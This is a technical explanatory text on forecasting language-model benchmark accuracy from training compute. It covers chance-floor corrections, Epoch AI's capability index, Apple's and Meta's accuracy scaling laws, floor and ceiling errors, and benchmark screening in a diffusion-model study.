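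Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses a simpler model with one capability per language model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without using compute or release dates, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. This is a plain sigmoid, and *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, presents the index in the same form.

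Epoch AI accounts for the chance floor before fitting its index. *Included benchmarks*, which lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, explains that Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing gets zero, so the index in effect uses a floored sigmoid. Epoch also adjusts the ceiling when it knows how many questions are faulty. The first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had an error rate of 43%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.40/0.57 = 70%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, mentions both the floor and the ceiling in a footnote.

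An invented four-option benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1 shows why the correction is needed. The last column gives the capability the formula would produce from raw accuracy.

| True capability | Rescaled accuracy | Raw accuracy | Capability from raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.018 | 0.264 | 134.7 |
| 115 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 135.8 |
| 125 | 0.119 | 0.339 | 138.3 |
| 145 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 150.1 |
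| 165 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 168.2 |

The estimate for the model at 115 is about 21 points too high, roughly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while the estimate for the strongest model is only 3 points too high. The weak models also become almost indistinguishable, since a true difference of 10 points between the first two shrinks to about 1. A model that only guessed would receive an estimate of 134 on this benchmark, and on a two-option benchmark its estimate would equal the benchmark's difficulty.

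The table holds difficulty and slope fixed. A full fit to uncorrected scores would estimate them too, so part of the error would make the benchmark look easier and its slope flatter. The rest would remain in the capability estimates, and its size would depend on each model's other tests. A weak model with only multiple-choice scores would have no other kind of score to lower its estimate.

Correcting for chance removes this bias but leaves the noise. With 1,000 questions, scores within one standard error of the second model's correspond to capabilities from about 110 to 119. Epoch raises negative rescaled scores to 0.001, because its noise model allows only values between 0 and 1. Since scores above chance are left unchanged, models that guess at random on such a test would average about 0.8% instead of zero.

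To avoid very uncertain estimates, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. On a four-option test, a rescaled score of 0.1 corresponds to a raw accuracy of 32.5%. If the rule used raw scores, a model that guessed at random on four such tests would qualify.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, an independent variant, leaves the scores unchanged and starts each benchmark's curve at its guessing floor. Both versions have the same expected scores, but the variant does not need to alter a below-chance result. A score of 23% on a four-option test stays 23%, and the noise term accounts for the 2-point gap below the 25% floor.

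## Accuracy fitted directly to compute: the Apple and Meta studies

The two-step method and the capability indices both relate compute to accuracy through another quantity. A developer who has trained a long series of models in the same way can try fitting accuracy to compute directly. At Apple, Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments on models with 40 million to 17 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy to training compute alone. Three quarters of the training text came from the web, and the rest was code and mathematics. Their main fits use models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio fixed, compute determines both a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on.

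They used twelve benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and SciQ (four-option science questions). On the other six, which include GSM8K and HumanEval, the model has to produce the answer, so the floor is practically zero. The twelve do not include MMLU, whose flat start caused problems in earlier studies.

### A power law for the logarithm of accuracy

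With r for rescaled accuracy and C for compute, Apple's law is

−ln r = A/C^α,

where A and α are positive constants, fitted separately for each benchmark. The left-hand side is 0 for a perfect score and grows without limit as r approaches 0, much like a loss. The law therefore has the same form as the classic power law for loss, without the limiting value E. (The resemblance is not exact, because −ln r is the logarithm of an average over questions, whereas a loss averages the logarithms.) Taking logarithms again gives a straight line,

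ln(−ln r) = ln A − α·ln C,

so a linear regression with two constants is enough.

Solving for r gives r = e^(−A/C^α), an S-shaped curve in ln C that statisticians call a Gompertz curve. Its slope is

dr/d(ln C) = α·r·(−ln r).

The product r·(−ln r) is largest at r = 1/e ≈ 0.37, where its derivative, −ln r − 1, is zero. A floored sigmoid is steepest at r = 0.5 and symmetric about that point. Apple's curve rises from the floor more abruptly and approaches the ceiling more gradually than the sigmoid does.

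For HellaSwag, the published table of constants lists A as 0.7504 and α as 13.3945. These labels can't be right, because they would make the predicted accuracy 100% for any realistic amount of compute. The numbers make sense if the first is e^(−α) and the second is ln A, so that α = 0.287 and A is about 656,000. For a model trained with 10²² operations, this gives

−ln r = A/C^α ≈ 0.316,

r = e^(−0.316) ≈ 0.729,

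accuracy = 0.252 + 0.748 × 0.729 ≈ 0.797,

where 0.252 is the floor. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, −ln r = A/N^α + B/D^β. At the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter, its constants give 0.793, which supports this reading of the table.

| Compute | −ln r | Rescaled accuracy r | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.45 | 0.012 | 0.261 |
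| 10¹⁹ | 2.30 | 0.100 | 0.327 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 0.305 | 0.480 |
| 10²¹ | 0.61 | 0.542 | 0.657 |
| 10²² | 0.32 | 0.729 | 0.797 |
| 10²³ | 0.16 | 0.849 | 0.887 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln r by 0.516. The curve is steepest at about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, where accuracy is 53%. A model trained with a hundredth of that compute covers 2% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, and one trained with a hundred times that compute covers 77%.

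This asymmetry matters a great deal to a forecaster who has only the lower part of the curve. Suppose HellaSwag accuracy follows the table, and the forecaster fits a floored sigmoid, with the right floor, to the values at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. The sigmoid forecasts 96% at 10²², where the table has 80%. The opposite mistake, fitting Apple's law to scores that follow a floored sigmoid, produces larger errors. When fitted to the three smallest models of the constructed four-option test, Apple's law forecasts 45% at 10¹⁰ parameters and 59% at 10¹¹, against true values of 62.5% and 91.1%. In both cases the floor is exactly right and the scores contain no noise.

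Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it matched the data, and they say its theoretical basis remains open. They compare it with a more flexible formula and with two-step forecasts, but not with a floored sigmoid in compute, so their results don't show which of the two S-shaped curves is closer to the truth.

### Floors measured from tiny models

Rescaling accuracy requires knowing the floor. Krajewski and colleagues measured it for five of the multiple-choice tests by averaging the scores of ten very small models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ operations. Together, the ten models used less than 0.003% of the compute of the largest run.

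| Test | Chance level | Measured floor |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 0.25 | 0.291 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.25 | 0.215 |
| SciQ | 0.25 | 0.304 |
| PIQA | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| HellaSwag | 0.25 | 0.252 |

For WinoGrande they kept the chance level of 0.50. Only HellaSwag's measured floor is practically equal to chance. The floors of ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and SciQ are 3.5 to 5.4 points from chance. A single guesser's score on 1,000 four-option questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation for those gaps.

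These are ranked-choice scores, adjusted for the length of the options. Even a tiny model has learned which words are common and which tend to occur together, so it doesn't rank the options at random. It scores above 1/k if the right answers tend to have the more familiar wording, and below 1/k if the wrong answers do.

The two ARC sets fit this explanation well. ARC Challenge consists of questions that simple word-matching programs answered wrongly, and ARC Easy contains the rest. A tiny model that relies on similar associations should therefore score below chance on ARC Challenge and above chance on ARC Easy. By the formula for filtered tests, (1 − m)/3, ARC Challenge's floor of 0.215 means that tiny models give the same wrong answer as the program on about 36% of the questions, instead of the 25% expected by coincidence. ARC Easy has about twice as many questions as ARC Challenge, so combining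 the sets gives a floor of about (2 × 0.291 + 0.215)/3 = 0.266, which removes most of the deviation from the chance level of 0.25.

SciQ needs a different explanation. Some of the ten tiny models may already have been able to answer a few questions, in which case 0.304 is too high for a floor. Apple's fitted curve predicts a SciQ score of 32% for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations and 39% for one trained with 10¹⁷. It would be safer to plot the tiny models' scores against compute first, and average only those that show no trend.

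Averaging over ten models also removes less noise than expected. If tiny models tend to pick the same answers, they get the same questions right by luck, and the standard error stays close to that of a single model. A floor measured at one company may also not hold at another, because it depends on the training text, the prompt and the length adjustment. For ARC Easy, the AI2 ladder's fitted floor was 0.35, so an analyst could choose 0.25, 0.29 or 0.35 as the floor for the same test.

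### What the five-point filter leaves out

The fit excludes every model that scores less than 5 points above the floor. On the fitted curves, accuracy passes this mark at about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for HellaSwag, 5.5 × 10¹⁹ for ARC Challenge and 1.2 × 10²⁰ for WinoGrande. The same model can therefore help forecast accuracy on HellaSwag but not on WinoGrande.

The filter doesn't completely remove the selection bias. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 5 points above the floor passes about half the time. When it passes on a test with 1,000 questions, its measured accuracy averages 6.2 points above the floor. This overestimates the excess by about a quarter, which is tolerable, unlike the sixfold overestimate for the smallest model in the constructed test.

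The filter excludes more models when the forecast is for an average over several tests. Krajewski and colleagues also forecast the mean rescaled score on ten of their benchmarks, and for this they excluded any model that was within 5 points of the floor on even one of them. WinoGrande, which the fitted curves show is the slowest to rise above the floor, therefore determines how large a model must be to be included. The forecast of the mean was good, with an average error of 1.2 points.

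Training data affects how long a family of models stays at the floor. The researchers trained a second series only on web pages from C4, and its scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. The law fitted the eight tests on which these models rose more than 10 points above chance. A flat curve can therefore mean that the training text lacks the subject, in which case a larger model trained on the same text may not help.

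### Forecasts for larger models

For the main test, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. They compared the law with two alternatives.

A broken power law is a power law whose exponent changes along the way. Caballero and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for many kinds of scaling curve. With one change of exponent, the formula is

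accuracy = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

When C is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent of C is −c₀. When C is far above d, the bracket is close to (C/d)^(1/f), which adds −c₁ to the exponent. The constant f, which does not denote the floor here, sets how gradually the exponent changes.

In the other alternative, the two-step method, Krajewski and colleagues predicted the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer from compute, then converted it to accuracy with either a straight line or a sigmoid with adjustable limits.

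| Method | Mean relative error on larger models | Mean absolute error (points) | R² on the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's law | 1.96% | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Broken power law | 2.71% | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-step, sigmoid | 6.35% | 4.7 | 0.974 |
| Two-step, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 | 0.943 |

These averages appear to cover only the five tests with measured floors, since the individual errors on those tests average exactly 1.96% and 2.71%. Over all twelve benchmarks, the errors are 4.72% for Apple's law and 4.96% for the broken power law, and each has the lower error on six. The main argument for Apple's law is that it fits about as well with two constants as the broken power law does with six.

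The extra constants also make the broken power law behave strangely outside the measured range. Fitted to all the GSM8K scores, it levels off at 152%. For ARC Easy, the fitted curve reaches a minimum of about 36.5% near 10¹⁷ operations and then rises again for smaller models, although the measured floor is 29%. In all twelve fits, the change of exponent is centred on an amount of compute larger than any in the study. The formula describes the middle of the curve well, but it doesn't give a reliable floor or ceiling.

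The gap between the direct and the two-step forecasts is much larger. Krajewski and colleagues attribute it to compounding, since an error in the predicted log-likelihood carries over into the predicted accuracy. This is plausible, but the two-step fits were also worse, on average, on the models used for fitting, so extrapolation can't explain the whole gap. Apple's law uses a floor measured beforehand, the two-step sigmoid's lower limit is fitted from the data, and the straight line has no limits. Because the methods also differ in their intermediate quantity, curve and number of constants, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the floor.

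The comparison also limited both methods to the same series of training runs. This removed the main advantage of the two-step method, whose second step can use checkpoints and other developers' models. A developer with few runs but many checkpoints could reach a different conclusion.

The AI2 ladder missed accuracy on ARC Challenge by 10 to 11 points and Apple's law missed it by only 0.7, but the ladder's forecasts also covered much larger gaps in compute. On Apple's curve, accuracy rises only about 10 points when compute increases 6.7-fold from 6 × 10²¹ operations, so a forecast over that range has much less room for error.

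Krajewski and colleagues tested how early a forecast becomes possible by moving the boundary between fitted and forecast models from 6 × 10¹⁹ up to 5 × 10²² operations. The direct fits reached a relative error below 10% with much smaller models than the two-step fits did. But the researchers conclude that extrapolation is reliable only above a threshold that varies by task, and that fits below it can be brittle. For a multiple-choice test, the threshold has to lie above the point where scores leave the floor, so fitting the law still requires models on the rising part of the curve.

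### Fitted ceilings

The law assumes that a large enough model would get every question right. For tests with faulty or ambiguous answer keys, Krajewski and colleagues add a constant:

−ln r = A/C^α + E.

As compute grows, r now approaches e^(−E) instead of 1. The fitted ceiling was 1 on seven of the twelve benchmarks. The table lists the other five, with the relative error on larger models before and after the change.

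| Test | Fitted ceiling | Error without ceiling | Error with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.903 | 1.86% | 0.30% |
| HellaSwag | 0.912 | 3.74% | 0.99% |
| LAMBADA | 0.947 | 3.45% | 2.27% |
| WinoGrande | 0.776 | 1.64% | 1.65% |
| WebQS | 0.510 | 7.28% | 1.26% |

LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and WebQS is a set of factual questions. For the multiple-choice tests, the ceiling applies to rescaled accuracy, so a ceiling of 0.912 on HellaSwag corresponds to a raw score of 93%, and 0.903 on PIQA to 95%. Both are plausible for tests with some bad questions. Krajewski and colleagues consider the ceilings for WinoGrande and WebQS unlikely to be correct, because all the fitted models were far from a perfect score on both.

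On WebQS, an implausible ceiling of 51% greatly improved the forecast. Over a short range of compute, this ceiling only makes the curve bend a little earlier, which happened to match the next few models. A good forecast over a sixfold increase in compute is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is right.

Some of the improvement may not come from the ceiling. On the programming test LBPP, the error fell from 13.4% to 6.2% even though the fitted ceiling was 1, which leaves the formula unchanged. The researchers had also switched from ordinary least squares to a fitting procedure that gives outliers less influence, and this could explain part of the gain on other tests too. On GSM8K, where the ceiling was also 1, the error rose from 9.7% to 11.0%.

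### Meta's power law for the logit

Bu and colleagues at Meta have the broader aim of predicting the whole course of a training run. They find that when they keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the learning curves of small and large models coincide after each is shifted and rescaled. A scaling law predicts where a large run will end, and the shared curve gives the path to that point. For multiple-choice tests, they apply this procedure to the floor-adjusted logit instead of accuracy.

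Their scaling law for the end point is a power law in compute. The logit is negative while rescaled accuracy is below one half and positive above it, whereas a pure power law never changes sign. The law therefore needs an added constant, like the one in their laws for loss:

ln((accuracy − f)/(1 − accuracy)) = ℓ + αC^β,

where f is the floor again. For HellaSwag, they also show a floored sigmoid with an adjustable ceiling E:

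accuracy = 0.25 + (E − 0.25)·σ(c₀ + c₁·ln C).

Both formulas describe the logit of a rescaled accuracy. For a floor f and a ceiling u, rescaled accuracy is

r = (accuracy − f)/(u − f),

and the same cancellation as for a ceiling of 1 gives

logit(r) = ln((accuracy − f)/(u − accuracy)).

With u = 1, this is the floor-adjusted logit on the left side of the power law. With f = 0.25 and u = E, it is linear in ln C under the sigmoid.

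If α and β are both negative, the term αC^β fades as compute grows, and accuracy levels off at f + (1 − f)·σ(ℓ). The power law then produces a ceiling below 1 without a separate constant for it. Near the floor, r is small and logit(r) is close to ln r, so the law becomes

−ln r ≈ −αC^β − ℓ.

Since −α is positive and β is negative, this is Apple's law plus a constant. The two companies' formulas would therefore rise from the chance floor in much the same way and differ mainly at higher accuracies. Meta's sigmoid behaves differently near the floor, where r is proportional to a power of compute.

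Bu and colleagues find that the power law and the sigmoid give similar curves for HellaSwag. This is reassuring for the model sizes they trained, but similar curves can diverge beyond the data, as the 96% and 80% forecasts for HellaSwag did. Bu and colleagues' most impressive forecasts on held-out runs are for loss. They used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. For accuracy, they show that the curves coincide and the end points fit, with a few outliers, such as a small model on ARC Easy.

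Assuming a floor of 0.25 is also safest for HellaSwag, where Apple measured 0.252. In their experiments with models that handle both text and images, Bu and colleagues apply the logit to the average accuracy on eight tests, whose questions have two, three or four options. Guessing would score 35.4% on average. If the floors of ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and PIQA deviated from chance as they did at Apple, this average would shift by only about half a percentage point, because one of the three deviations is negative. An average over tests is therefore less sensitive to mistaken floors than a single test, just as the guessing parameters of exam questions average out over a whole exam.

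### How noise and a wrong floor change the logit

The price of the floor-adjusted logit is noise. Multiplying the standard error of accuracy by the steepness of the transformation gives

standard error of logit = (1 − f)/(accuracy − f) × √(accuracy/((1 − accuracy)·n))

on a test with n questions. With 1,000 questions and a floor of 0.25, an accuracy of 0.30 has a standard error of

0.75/0.05 × √(0.30/(0.70 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.31,

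and an accuracy of 0.60 has one of

0.75/0.35 × √(0.60/(0.40 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.08.

The two models' errors in accuracy are almost equal, at 1.4 and 1.5 points, but on the logit scale they differ by a factor of 3.7. Inverse-variance weighting would therefore give the stronger model 3.7² ≈ 14 times the weight. Ordinary least squares weights both equally, which gives the noisier model too much influence on the fitted line.

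The standard errors vary less under Apple's transformation, ln(−ln r). For the same two scores, they are 0.11 and 0.06, so the ideal weights differ by a factor of only about 3.4. Together with the five-point filter, this makes ordinary least squares fairly safe for Apple's law. Neither transformation changes how much information a score provides about the curve, but an unweighted fit loses less of that information with Apple's.

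A wrong floor does its damage at the same end of the scale. Suppose that the true floor is 0.29, as on ARC Easy, and the analyst assumes 0.25. A score of 0.33 then has a logit of

ln(0.08/0.67) = −2.13 instead of ln(0.04/0.67) = −2.82.

The logit for a score of 0.60 hardly changes, from −0.25 to −0.13. If the two scores come from successive models in a series, the logit appears to rise by 1.99 between them instead of 2.56, so the slope is 22% too low. For a third model, one equal step further on, the analyst forecasts 90% accuracy instead of 94%.

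Four points is a modest error, because the model at 60% already fixes the middle of the curve. The same mistake distorts the fit far more when all the models are near the floor. If two models score 0.31 and 0.33 and the true floor is 0.29, their logits are −3.54 and −2.82, a rise of 0.72. With an assumed floor of 0.25, the logits become −2.44 and −2.13, and the rise shrinks to 0.32, less than half the true value.

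An assumed floor can also be too high. Tiny models score 0.215 on ARC Challenge. If the analyst sets the floor at 0.25, a model that scores 0.24 has improved on the tiny models, but its logit is undefined because its score is below the assumed floor. Such models drop out of the fit, so accuracy appears to start rising at a higher level of compute than it does.

### Screening benchmarks

A researcher can also exclude tests on which models score no better than chance. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* before comparing ten language model designs. One was an ordinary model that predicts text from left to right. The other nine were diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words and can produce several at once, but need 3 to 13 times as much training compute to reach the same loss.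 The researchers scored the best model of each design at each of five levels of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, on eleven benchmarks.

For each benchmark, they then averaged the accuracy over the ten designs and checked whether it rose with compute. Eight benchmarks passed and three did not:

- On WinoGrande, which has two options, average accuracy was still 50.8% at the highest level of compute.
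- On BoolQ, accuracy fell as compute grew.
- COPA did improve, but it has only 100 questions, so the standard error of a single score is 4.8 points. On every other benchmark it is at most 2 points. In an average over nine tests, COPA alone would contribute about two thirds of the variance.

Bhagia and colleagues had left out WinoGrande and BoolQ too. Apple's curve for WinoGrande suggests that Wang and colleagues stopped too early. The curve gives 50.9% at 10¹⁹ operations and 54.6% at 10²⁰. A diffusion model trained with 10²⁰ operations is roughly equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 10¹⁹. The comparison is rough because the training texts differ. BoolQ is harder to interpret because its answer key contains more yes than no, so a drop in accuracy can come from a weaker preference for "yes" as well as from a loss of skill.

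For five of the ten designs, the researchers compared loss with average accuracy on the remaining eight tests. Loss and accuracy ranked these designs in the same order at the three highest levels of compute, and the differences at the two lowest were within the noise. The match was looser across all ten designs. At the highest level, one diffusion design scored 42.6% and another, with a lower loss, scored 42.3%. The screening used the average over all ten designs, so it doesn't bias this comparison in favour of any of them, but it does limit the result to benchmarks whose scores respond to compute in this range. The result doesn't show that loss predicts benchmark scores in general, because the screening removed the tests on which loss did not predict scores at this scale.

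Screening tests by their average score can also keep a test on which some designs still score near the floor. At the lowest level of compute, the standard diffusion model scores 32.1% on ARC Easy, 7 points above chance but only 3 above the floor that Apple measured, so it would fail Apple's five-point filter. OpenBookQA is a more doubtful case. Its average score rises from 25.7% to 27.6%, compared with 25% for chance, and all the models answer the same 500 questions. One of the diffusion designs scores 25.4% at the lowest level of compute and 24.8% at the highest.
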